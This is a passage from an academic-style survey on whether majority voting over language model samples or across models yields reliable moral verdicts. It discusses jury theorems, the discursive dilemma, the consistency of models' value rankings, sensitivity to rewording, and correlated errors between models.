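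A society's settled norms are easier to investigate. A researcher can interview its members or read its laws and professional codes before collecting any verdicts from models. A voter is then better than chance if it matches the norm more than half the time. But a society may have no settled view of an unfamiliar situation, and competence is undefined in such cases. Shared upbringing also has a different effect under this standard, because voters become good at reporting the norms by growing up with them. Norms can be terrible, however, and a model that faithfully reproduced those of a slaveholding society would count as highly competent.

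Annotator majorities are the easiest to use, since the researcher only has to count matches. They also meet the theorem's requirement, provided the annotators finish before the models vote. What they measure depends on who the annotators are and how many there are. The encyclopedia discusses a similar standard, on which an option is collectively correct if it is correct for most individuals, and notes that the correct option can change as the group grows. If 60 percent of a population judges a case acceptable and 40 percent does not, the majority of five randomly chosen annotators will judge it acceptable only 68 percent of the time. A model that always gave the population's majority view would therefore be marked wrong on nearly a third of such cases. A majority count also ignores how strongly people feel, so 60 people who mildly approve outweigh 40 who are appalled.

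### Circular scoring

Developers train language models on text that people wrote, then often adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. If researchers score the models against the majority view of similar people, we should expect a high score whether or not those people are right. The score can measure how well a model predicts human opinion, but treating it as evidence of moral accuracy is circular.

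How often a model agrees with the human majority can differ greatly from how often it is morally right. Suppose moral truth exists, and on each of 100 cases a model gives the human majority's verdict with probability 0.9. That probability could be the same whether the human majority is right about 80 of the cases or only 40.

| | Humans right on 80 cases | Humans right on 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
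| Agreement with humans, one sample | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with humans, unlimited vote | 100% | 100% |
| Moral accuracy, one sample | 74% | 42% |
| Moral accuracy, unlimited vote | 80% | 40% |

The researcher sees only the top two rows, which are the same in both versions. Voting removes the model's occasional departures from human opinion, so the measured score rises by ten points in both versions. Moral accuracy rises by six points in one version and falls by two in the other, because the model was right in some of the cases where it departed from human opinion.

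Breaking the circle would require evidence independent of both the training text and the annotators. One could train a model only on text from before some change in moral opinion and see whether its majority verdicts match the later opinion. But that test assumes the later opinion is the better one. Factual errors are easier to catch. If a model's verdict depends on the prediction that telling the mother will ruin the family, experience can show that such predictions are usually false.

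### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Suppose 70 of 100 dilemmas involve acceptable behaviour, and a model answers "acceptable" to everything. It scores 70 percent, but its competence is 1 on the 70 acceptable cases and 0 on the other 30. A majority vote of a thousand such models gives the same verdicts, so it also scores 70 percent.

In *Collective Wisdom*, List avoids this problem by using two measures of reliability. An agent's positive reliability is the probability that it accepts a claim that is true, and its negative reliability is the probability that it does not accept one that is false. If the claim is "this action is acceptable", the constant model has positive reliability 1 and negative reliability 0. The average is 0.5, the same as for a coin. Overall accuracy needs a higher baseline than a coin's 50 percent, because a program that always gives the most common verdict scores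 70 percent on this set.

Beating both baselines still doesn't guarantee that voting will help. For example, a single sample from a model with positive reliability 0.9 and negative reliability 0.3 is right on 72 percent of the 100 cases, and the two reliabilities average 0.6. Unlimited voting lowers accuracy to 70 percent, because the majority verdict is always positive, even on the negative cases that a single sample sometimes gets right.

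In this example, about 90 percent of the samples are "acceptable" when the action is acceptable and about 70 percent when it is not, so a rule that required 80 percent would separate acceptable from unacceptable actions perfectly, given enough samples. The encyclopedia reports more generally that the best rule for choosing between two options may require more or less than half of the votes. But to choose the threshold, the researcher must estimate both reliabilities, which again requires a standard of correctness.

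Unequal reliability is especially likely when one option is much more specific than the other. If voters are asked whether telling the mother was the *only* acceptable thing the sister could have done, those who think of several alternatives will usually say no. They will therefore usually be right when the correct answer is no and wrong when it is yes. The encyclopedia calls this the problem of incredible truths.

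### Jury theorems and the public good

Political philosophers have argued for decades over whether votes can find right answers to questions about values. Hawthorne argues in *Voting in Search of the Public Good* that they can. He draws conceptions of the public good from Aristotle, Locke, Rousseau, Mill and Rawls, and argues that jury theorems apply to any of them. If one of two policies better promotes the public good on a given conception, a large electorate will very probably choose it, provided that voters' average competence is above one half and they follow their own judgment instead of a faction's. Voters need no clear idea of the public good to do this. Hawthorne remarks that the theorems apply "even if voters are mindless idiots", so a language model need not understand morality for them to apply.

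He also gives a lower bound on the majority's reliability. If $r$ is average competence, above one half, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the share of correct votes, the majority is right with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2/(r-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

With 1,001 independent voters who each have competence 0.6, the lower bound on the probability that the majority is correct is 98 percent. If the average covariance between two voters is 0.01, an error correlation of only about 0.04, the bound drops to 49 percent. The true probability may be much higher, but the bound no longer guarantees that the majority is more likely to be right than wrong.

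To explain why public debate need not destroy independence, Hawthorne imagines a sledgehammer striking a box of a thousand pennies. How each penny bends depends on its neighbours, but when someone later tosses the pennies, each lands independently of the rest. Similarly, training can give language models related biases while their votes remain independent conditional on that training. If training biases most of the models towards the wrong verdict, as if the hammer had bent most of the pennies towards tails, a correct majority is very unlikely despite this independence.

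Hawthorne's general version of the theorem does not help anyone choose between conceptions of the public good, and moral disputes are often about that choice. If the Lockean and Rawlsian conceptions favour opposite policies, a voter who picks the Lockean policy with probability 0.6 picks the Rawlsian one with probability 0.4. The same large majority is then almost certainly right by the Lockean standard and almost certainly wrong by the Rawlsian one.

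Other theorists doubt that politics should aim at correct answers. Russell Muirhead thinks democracy is valuable because its procedures are legitimate, and that much of politics consists in deciding what counts as a problem and balancing competing claims. He criticizes Hélène Landemore, who argues that large and diverse groups are good at finding correct answers, though she sets aside deep disagreement about values. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* (2016) replies to Muirhead that purely procedural accounts of legitimacy fail, so a democracy's legitimacy must depend partly on its ability to get things right. *Epistemic Democracy and Its Critics* describes a more modest position, that democracy tends to produce better decisions even if "the truth" is too strong a word for them. A jury theorem with two options is compatible with this position, since the correct option need only be the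 better of the two.

Estlund's view falls between these two. He argues that if fairness were the whole point of voting, a coin toss would do just as well, because everyone would have the same chance of influencing the result, which is zero. People object to settling elections by coin toss partly because they expect voters' opinions to be better than random. Yet he thinks there are "fatal obstacles" to applying Condorcet's theorem to democracy, and the encyclopedia reports that he rejects its assumption about competence. He compares democratic decisions with the verdict of a properly run trial. A jailer should respect the verdict even when it is mistaken, because the trial has some tendency to be right and people with different outlooks can accept it as a procedure. A democratic procedure with these features gives citizens a reason to obey a law, but not much reason to believe that it is just.

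A citizen who loses an election has at least had a fair say, but no one owes a say to 25 samples from a language model, so their majority has no claim to respect as the result of a fair procedure. Any authority it has as a moral verdict must come from its being likely to be correct, and Estlund doubts that a jury theorem can establish this for human voters.

### Agreement as evidence

If most people, or most models, share a moral belief, is that a reason to hold it? Epistemologists discuss the general question under the heading of peer disagreement. The encyclopedia cites Adam Elga, Thomas Kelly and Jennifer Lackey, among others, on how to revise one's beliefs after learning what others believe. Many writers on the subject hold that the number of peers, their competence and their independence all matter. One objection to applying this to moral beliefs is that people tend to hold the ones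 they grew up with, and might have held them whether or not they were true.

In probability theory, agreement supports a belief only to the extent that people would be less likely to agree if the belief were false. Suppose a society's moral tradition is right on a certain kind of question with probability 0.6, and everyone follows the tradition. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, a belief is 60 percent likely to be true once we learn that one member accepts it, and still 60 percent likely once we learn that a million do. A second tradition that developed independently, was equally reliable and reached the same view would raise the probability to 69 percent.

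If the objection is only that upbringing explains the agreement, it would also discredit arithmetic, since children learn from adults that seven times eight is 56. Agreement that comes from upbringing is suspect when the adults would have taught the same thing even if the truth had been different. They would not have kept teaching wrong sums, because these lead to shortages and quarrels that people notice. A defender of moral traditions can similarly argue that bad norms cause suffering and people eventually revolt against them. But norms can also survive for centuries because they benefit whoever has the power to enforce them. Agreement between distant cultures is better evidence than agreement within one, though shared human nature could also lead different cultures to the same mistake.

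Lackey's work distinguishes several kinds of independence, and models can have some without the others. Five models may answer separately, each with its own reasoning, even though they were trained on text that reflects the same traditions. If all five agreed about the sister's case, their agreement would be good evidence of what those traditions imply about it, but little better than a single report of the traditions as evidence of whether she acted acceptably.

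### Coherence and the discursive dilemma

List distinguishes two things one might want from a group's judgments. One is correspondence with the facts, which is the subject of jury theorems. The other is coherence, which requires at least that the judgments do not contradict each other. Coherence does not guarantee truth, but one can check it without an answer key.

Majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments even when each voter's judgments are consistent. Suppose everyone agrees that the sister's action was acceptable if and only if her mother had a claim to know, telling her was likely to do more good than harm, and the sister had not promised to keep quiet. Three voters judge as follows.

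| | Claim to know | More good than harm | No promise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | Yes | Yes | No | Unacceptable |
| Voter B | Yes | No | Yes | Unacceptable |
| Voter C | No | Yes | Yes | Unacceptable |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unacceptable |

Each premise wins by two votes to one, and together the premises imply that the action was acceptable, yet the voters unanimously call it unacceptable. This conflict is called the discursive dilemma. List gives a historical case with two premises, taken from the political theorist Jon Elster. In the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, one majority wanted a stable regime and another thought that a second chamber would bring stability, but a third majority opposed the second chamber.

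Changing the voting rule does not easily prevent inconsistent judgments. Dietrich and List considered rules that accept any combination of coherent individual judgments, answer every question, and decide each one in the same way, using only the votes on it. These conditions seem modest, but Dietrich and List proved that if the questions are logically connected in a non-trivial way, the only such rules that always produce consistent judgments copy the judgments of one fixed voter or reverse them.

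The usual solution is to vote on either the premises or the verdict, but not both. A premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the verdict from the results, while a conclusion-based procedure votes only on the verdict. Self-consistency is conclusion-based, since it discards the reasoning and counts final answers. The choice can greatly affect accuracy. Suppose 25 independent voters are each right about each of the sister's three premises with probability 0.75, whether the premise is true or false, and make independent errors on different premises. If her action was acceptable, a single voter gets all three premises right, and so reaches that verdict, with probability $0.75^3$, or about 0.42. The majority verdict of the 25 is then right only about 21 percent of the time, while the premise-based procedure is right 99 percent of the time. With three premises,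 adding voters makes the conclusion-based vote more accurate on acceptable actions only if voters are right about each premise more than 79 percent of the time.

The calculation favours asking models about premises, but someone has to choose the premises, and a different choice can change the verdict. Many moral judgments also weigh considerations against each other and do not follow from a checklist. And List notes, about the French case, that a normative premise may have no independent truth value. Still, separating the premises shows where the doubt lies. Whether the sister made a promise is a factual question, so researchers can measure models' competence on it. They need a moral standard only for whether the mother has a claim to know.

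### Averaged answers and rankings of values

Comparing options two at a time can produce another kind of incoherence. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking from worst to least bad fits its judgments. A set of judgments without such cycles is called transitive. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for transitivity: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

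They used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the values behind moral judgment: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each question described violations of two principles and asked which was morally worse. Each of the 21 pairs of principles appeared at six levels of severity and in two orders, which made 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all. They read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first token of its answer, rather than sampling answers.

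Thirty-six of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that the model favoured the higher-ranked violation in every pair with probability at least 0.5. Only 8 did so with probability at least 0.9, and 6 of those were from GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested whether a model might be drawing on a mixture of several rankings, and 13 sets passed. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad.

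Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair. Four of the five models now passed both the weak single-ranking test and the mixture test. All four ranked violations of physical care first and disloyalty last, as most human participants in an earlier experiment had done. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 separate sets did. The researchers call this consistency an "aggregation artifact" because the averaged structure matched no individual set.

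Averaging can turn cyclic preferences into a consistent ranking. Suppose that in one set a model picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with 0.9 and C over A with 0.6, which is a cycle. In another set the three probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which is a cycle in the opposite direction. The averages are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.35, which fit the ranking A, B, C.

"Artifact" may be slightly too strong for part of the result. Researchers average over presentation order to cancel a model's preference for whichever option comes first, and what remains could be a real but weak tendency. Averaging over severity levels is harder to defend, because it combines judgments about different cases. The four models may also have agreed because they were responding to severity and not to the principle, since human raters had judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations at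 every level. The five models answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether deliberation would make their choices more consistent.

Majority voting over repeated samples would not have produced such orderly results, because sampling one prompt many times shows which option the model favours on that prompt but does not cancel the effect of word order. In the 24 sets that failed the weak test, a majority over enough samples of each pair would almost certainly have reproduced the cycle. If moral wrongness can be ranked, at least one verdict in every such cycle is wrong, however large its majority.

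## Experiments that sample one model many times

A model may give a wrong verdict on a question it usually gets right or on one it usually gets wrong. Repeated sampling shows which case applies, which a single answer cannot do. The model's usual answer is its settled leaning, and departures from that answer are run-to-run noise. A majority vote keeps the leaning and removes the noise, including any departures that were correct.

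How much a vote can change depends on how often the samples disagree. Suppose three samples split two to one on a share $s$ of yes-or-no questions and agree on the rest. The majority overrules a single sample only when that sample is the odd one out, which happens on a third of the split questions. If the majority is right in a share $q$ of the splits, voting changes accuracy by

$$\frac{s}{3}\,(2q-1).$$

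If the samples split on 9 percent of questions, even a majority that was right in every split would add only three points.

### School mathematics and hard science questions

The early gains were much larger than that. In 2022, self-consistency added about 18 points to PaLM-540B's score on grade-school mathematics, because its samples differed a lot and the wrong answers were spread over many different values. Bahuguna (2026) notes in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* that many users came to see voting as a safe way to raise accuracy, and then tests the idea on harder questions.

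The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, at a temperature of 0.7. On 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama, a vote over the 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample. Yet voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

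Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the gains can be larger than the losses. Each question has four options. If the right answer is not the model's most common one, the model gives it less than half the time, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 percentage points. If the right answer is the most common one, the model may give it only slightly more than a quarter of the time, and voting can then raise accuracy by nearly 75 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

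The share of questions harmed makes voting look worse than it is, because a question counts as harmed if voting lowers its accuracy at all, even from 2 percent to zero. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63 percent of the questions, and on most of those a single sample was occasionally right. The 56.6 percent therefore mostly reflects that Qwen's most common answer to a hard science question is usually wrong. Llama is a weaker test because its single samples were barely more accurate than guessing.

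More worryingly, agreement among the samples was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent at middling agreement and 33.9 percent when less than half agreed. Llama's most agreed-on answers were right 28.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than its more divided ones, though the high-agreement group had only 35 questions.

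Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepts the leading answer if at least six of the first eight samples agree and otherwise votes over all 64. The rule was about as accurate as always voting over 64 samples and used about a third fewer. Using an answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would have raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 14 points over a single sample, so a method that could predict that number could improve accuracy.

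The probability the model assigned to its final letter did not help either. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically favoured the letter it gave by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already fixed the answer by the time the model writes the letter. In an early version of the paper, Bahuguna wrote that agreement fails because confidence generally does not track correctness, but has since withdrawn that explanation and has no replacement.

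Agreement is more useful when a model gets most questions right. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four larger models ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents, which the models could search for and read before answering. On a single run, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B were right 74 to 82 percent of the time. Three runs agreed on slightly more than half of the questions, and on those the three models were right 87 to 88 percent of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy was only about one percentage point higher on the questions where three runs agreed.

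Taking the majority of three helped much less, adding 2.0 points for Llama and between 0.1 and 0.7 for the others. Mehta attributes this to the model's tendency to take the same wrong step early in each search, which commits the run to a wrong path. Claude made 61 percent of its errors on questions where its ten runs had followed at most two different sequences of actions. The figure was 25 percent for Llama, which gained most from voting.

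Agreement among samples partly reflects how easy a question is. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, Claude's consistency was no longer related to its accuracy, possibly because it was consistent and right on most questions. The relationship remained for the other three models but was weak for two of them. On moral questions, near-unanimous samples may likewise mean that the case is easy, or that the model has a firm view.

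### How closely samples of one model match

Samples of one model are independent on any one question, but across many questions they can get almost the same ones right and wrong. This happens when the model is almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on the others.

Li and Hai had 28 models each vote three times, at a temperature of 0.7, on whether to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The latent correlation between samples of the same model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of the three votes reduced loss by 0.001 on average, where loss is the rate of wrong rejections plus a weighted rate of wrong approvals.

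At a latent correlation of 0.84, the error-floor formula gives 18 percent for a voter with competence 0.8, so unlimited sampling would lower its error rate only from 20 to 18 percent. Changing the number of votes needed for approval also did little for committees made up of one model's samples. When Li and Hai chose this threshold to suit the costs and the estimated correlations, these committees had 2.0 percent less loss than under majority rule, compared with 19.9 percent less for committees that included different models.

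The design of the experiment probably raised the correlation between samples of the same model. The models had to answer with one word, and Li and Hai had turned off the reasoning that some of them would normally do first. In a smaller check, five models reasoned before voting on 200 factual claims. For the false claims, the correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 0.98). Reasoning seems to make samples less alike, but not close to independent.

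Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found a larger benefit from voting. They asked three models whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles, ran each model three times, and compared the answers with human labels. Accuracy in the table is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries. Self-agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

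| Model | Self-agreement | Average single run | Majority of three | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If each model used both labels about equally often, these alphas would mean that two runs disagreed on roughly 34 percent of summaries for Llama, 19 percent for DeepSeek and 11 percent for Qwen. A majority of three runs overrules a single run half as often as two runs disagree, which would be on about 17, 9 and 5 percent of summaries. Given how small the gains were, the majority must then have been right in only about 57 to 63 percent of the splits, so a two-to-one vote is weak evidence that the majority's label is correct.

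Voting helped in *Rating Roulette* because the samples varied. It hardly helped Li and Hai's models, whose samples did not vary. It is less clear why the samples in *Rating Roulette* varied. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 write out long reasoning before they answer, so there are more points at which chance can change the result. But Llama was the least consistent of the three, and telling it to think step by step barely changed its self-agreement. The task may matter more than the length of the reasoning. Haldar and Hockenmaier's prompt listed five kinds of inconsistency, including the omission of "key points". What counts as a key point is open to interpretation, so a model may be close to undecided about many summaries.

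Turning sampling off made each model perfectly consistent but slightly less accurate than its average sampled run, so it is not a low-compute substitute for a vote. Without sampling, the software picks the most probable token at each step. The probability of a verdict is the sum over all the lines of reasoning that lead to it, so the verdict reached this way can differ from the most probable one.

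### Repeated answers to moral questions

Moral questions have no agreed answer key, so experiments on them mostly measure how stable a model's verdicts are. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Fifteen models from 2023 and 2024 rated their agreement with nine statements about utilitarian ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was that it is morally wrong to keep money one doesn't really need if donating it would greatly benefit others. Each model rated every statement ten times under each of six sets of instructions.

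Marraffini and colleagues averaged each model's answers separately for statements about helping everyone impartially and statements about harming some people to benefit a greater number. They judged the answers behind 25 of the 30 averages consistent enough for the average to be meaningful, although they chose the cut-off by eye. Most models differed clearly from a comparison group of 282 people. On impartial help, the people averaged 3.65, slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Gemini Pro 1.0 averaged 5.82 and its successor, Gemini Pro 1.5, averaged 3.15. Sampling either version more would give a more precise estimate of its leaning but wouldn't bring the two leanings closer together, and they can't both match the same moral standard.

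The most detailed resampling data on moral verdicts come from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit dilemmas. For each one, a model had to say whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or decline to give a verdict. On a random 200 dilemmas they drew 15 samples per model at a temperature of 0.4 and calculated the normalized entropy of the verdicts,

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k,$$

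where $p_k$ is the share of samples that gave verdict $k$. It is 0 if all the samples agree and 1 if they spread evenly over the five verdicts. A 14–1 split gives 0.15 and an 8–7 split gives 0.43.

They also ran every dilemma three times. The table shows how often the three runs did not all give the same verdict, and how often a verdict changed after someone edited or retold the story.

| Model | Mean normalized entropy | Three runs not unanimous | Changed after surface edit | Changed after new point of view |
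|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.093 | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 0.087 | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

GPT-4.1 would have the same average entropy if its runs split 8–7 on one dilemma in ten and agreed completely on the other nine. A majority of three would overrule a single run on about 1.3 percent of dilemmas for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 percent for DeepSeek V3. Under any scoring standard, voting over three samples can therefore change each model's accuracy by at most that much.

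These models date from late 2024 and early 2025. Li and Hai's experiment included much newer ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but neither it nor Mehta's included moral questions. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that newer and larger models were generally more consistent from run to run. If this also holds for moral verdicts, voting has even less noise to remove from current models' answers.

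### When a new wording reverses the verdict

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the surface edits by removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared the verdict on each edited story with the majority of three runs on the original, and they attribute the 7.5 percent of changes mostly to run-to-run noise. That explanation fits DeepSeek V3 better than GPT-4.1, whose verdicts changed almost twice as often after a surface edit as they varied across three runs of the original. Their measure of noise is also generous, since it counts a dilemma as inconsistent if any one of its three runs differs. The edits probably had a small effect of their own on the more consistent models.

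Changing the point of view had a much larger effect than the surface edits. One version kept the first person but removed the forum's special vocabulary, which changed 21.3 percent of verdicts. The other told the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and changed 27.3 percent. More than a third of the dilemmas kept their verdicts under the surface edits but not under these retellings.

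Some of these changes may not be mistakes, since a retelling can subtly change how deliberate an action seems, as the researchers acknowledge. They also adapted the evaluation instructions to each format, so some of the changes may come from the instructions rather than the story. However, two reviewers read 100 edited dilemmas of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict.

A change of verdict can also be minor, such as from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault". Across all the edits to the stories, 58 percent of verdict changes reversed whether the narrator was to blame. The share was 28 percent for GPT-4.1 and 78 percent for Qwen2.5, so a study with only two possible verdicts would have found GPT-4.1 considerably more stable.

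In one of the dilemmas, a man's girlfriend often has severe anxiety after caffeine. She asks him for a cup of Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure, and she feels judged. He ends his post by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models found no one at fault. When the ending was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. His actions were the same in both versions, although one could argue that his certainty is evidence of his attitude.

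The format of the question also mattered. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models for verdicts on 1,200 original and edited stories in three structured formats. In one, the model gave its verdict and then explained it, and in another it explained first. The third moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate text that developers place before the user's message. On average, two formats produced the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time. Moving the instructions changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts on unedited stories, although GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the same prompt was repeated unchanged.

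These percentages are probably higher than they would be for typical posts, because the researchers chose equal numbers of stories from four verdict categories. In the full set, more than half of all verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. But the differences between formats are too large to be due to noise alone.

Across all comparisons between formats, 1,715 changes in verdict cleared a narrator whom the model had blamed and only 395 did the reverse, so a majority vote over samples in one format repeats that format's bias. When models were not told to judge, they mostly offered support and practical advice. A second model sorted these replies into the five categories, and only 9.2 percent blamed the narrator alone, compared with 38.2 percent when the model had to give a verdict first. This sorting is imprecise. Two human annotators chose the same category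 for only 66 percent of a sample of replies, though they agreed much more often on whether the narrator was to blame at all.

Longer reasoning did not make the verdicts stable. Four reasoning models, o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, had an overall change rate of 19.4 percent on the same 1,200 stories. Some visibly rechecked their conclusions, but mostly on dilemmas where verdicts were unstable anyway. Verdicts agreed 37.9 percent of the time when rechecking appeared in all three formats, compared with 76.2 percent when it appeared in none.

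Suppose a model judges the sister who told her mother about her brother's lost job, and answers "acceptable" with probability 0.95 when the sister tells the story and 0.10 when a neutral narrator does. Then 25 answers to the first version would be almost unanimously "acceptable", and 25 answers to the second almost unanimously "unacceptable". If both versions describe the same action in the same circumstances, one of these majorities is wrong. Drawing more samples would make both look more certain without correcting the wrong one.

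The variance of the verdict shows how much of the disagreement is out of reach. Let $V$ be 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable", and let $p_w$ be the probability of "acceptable" under wording $w$. If someone picks one of the two wordings at random, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(V) = \mathbb{E}\left[p_w(1-p_w)\right] + \operatorname{Var}(p_w).$$

The first term, here 0.069, comes from differences between runs, and the second, here 0.181, comes from differences between wordings. Repeated sampling under one wording averages out the first term but leaves the second, which is 72 percent of the total. Averaging out the second term requires varying the wording.

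A divided vote is still a sign that the verdict is less stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimated the probability that editing a story would change the verdict, given the entropy of the samples on the original. At an entropy of 0.4, close to an 8–7 split, the probability was between 0.35 and 0.55, depending on the model. When almost all the samples agreed, it was still between 0.15 and 0.25.

A verdict that survives rewording may also be wrong. Bahuguna cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Sixty percent of the models' errors came on questions where their answers were at least 80 percent consistent across rewordings with the same meaning. Those errors came from settled leanings, so neither resampling nor rewording would have exposed them.

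### People who answer the same question twice

People can sometimes improve on their first answer by guessing again and averaging the two guesses, an effect psychologists call the "crowd within". In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked them to guess again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one. When the second guess came immediately, averaging helped about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess would have. After three weeks, it helped about a third as much.

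Numerical guesses can be too high one time and too low the next, so averaging them cancels some of the error. Verdicts such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" have no middle value, and a majority vote corrects a mistake only if most of the other samples do not make it. The delay between guesses probably helped people because they had partly forgotten their first guess and thought of different facts. A model in a fresh conversation has no memory of its first answer, so waiting makes no difference. Only the random choice of tokens changes between samples.

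## Measurements of shared error across different models

A panel of different models can correct mistakes that repeated sampling of one model leaves in place, provided that its members make different mistakes. To test whether they do, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, so they have used tasks with an agreed answer key, such as exam questions, mathematics problems and product descriptions. Moral questions have no such key, and models could share more or fewer of their errors on them than on the tasks studied.

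### How often models give the same wrong answer

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. Most of its data come from two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

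Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, the average pair agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if models picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random picks. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random picks would.

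Models that err independently can still agree more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 75 percent of wrong answers go to one option, 15 percent to another and 10 percent to the last, two independent models will give the same answer on about 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong. So the Helm figure does not by itself show that the models learned the same mistakes from the same text. The cause makes little difference to a vote, since wrong votes concentrate on the tempting option either way.

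Some of the overlap is hard to explain by tempting wrong answers alone. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both got about 22 percent of the Helm questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public information that connects the two models.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. In a regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60 percent of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74 percent. Coming from the same company added only two points. On Hugging Face, a shared company and a shared base architecture each added seven or eight points, and high accuracy in both models added about five. In both datasets, the strong models that someone would naturally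 choose for a panel were more likely than weak ones to pick the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Mistakes in the answer keys may account for part of this, since accurate models would agree on the right answer and the key would mark both wrong.

Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure, which Kim and colleagues describe. It adjusts for accuracy, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability a model gives to each option as well as its final choice. Goel and colleagues also found that models grading other models tend to favour those similar to themselves, and they studied what happens when a weaker model's labels are used to train a stronger one. Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that on creative tasks, where no answer is wrong, models' responses were much more similar to each other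 than people's were.

Shared errors distort scores whenever one model's answers are used to grade other models. Kim and colleagues tested this by using several strong models as judges. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had itself got wrong. A study that scored models' moral verdicts against another model's verdicts would have the same problem.

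For yes-or-no verdicts, the relevant measure is the error correlation $\phi$, which captures how often two models are wrong about the same question. Agreement on wrong answers is not useful here, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

Kim and colleagues' third task comes closest to a moral judgment. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences across models. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. This probably overstates how much error the models share, because any quirk in the human rating affects every model's difference. If the person rated one résumé too harshly, all 20 models would appear too generous about it. Moral verdicts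 scored against a few annotators would have the same problem.

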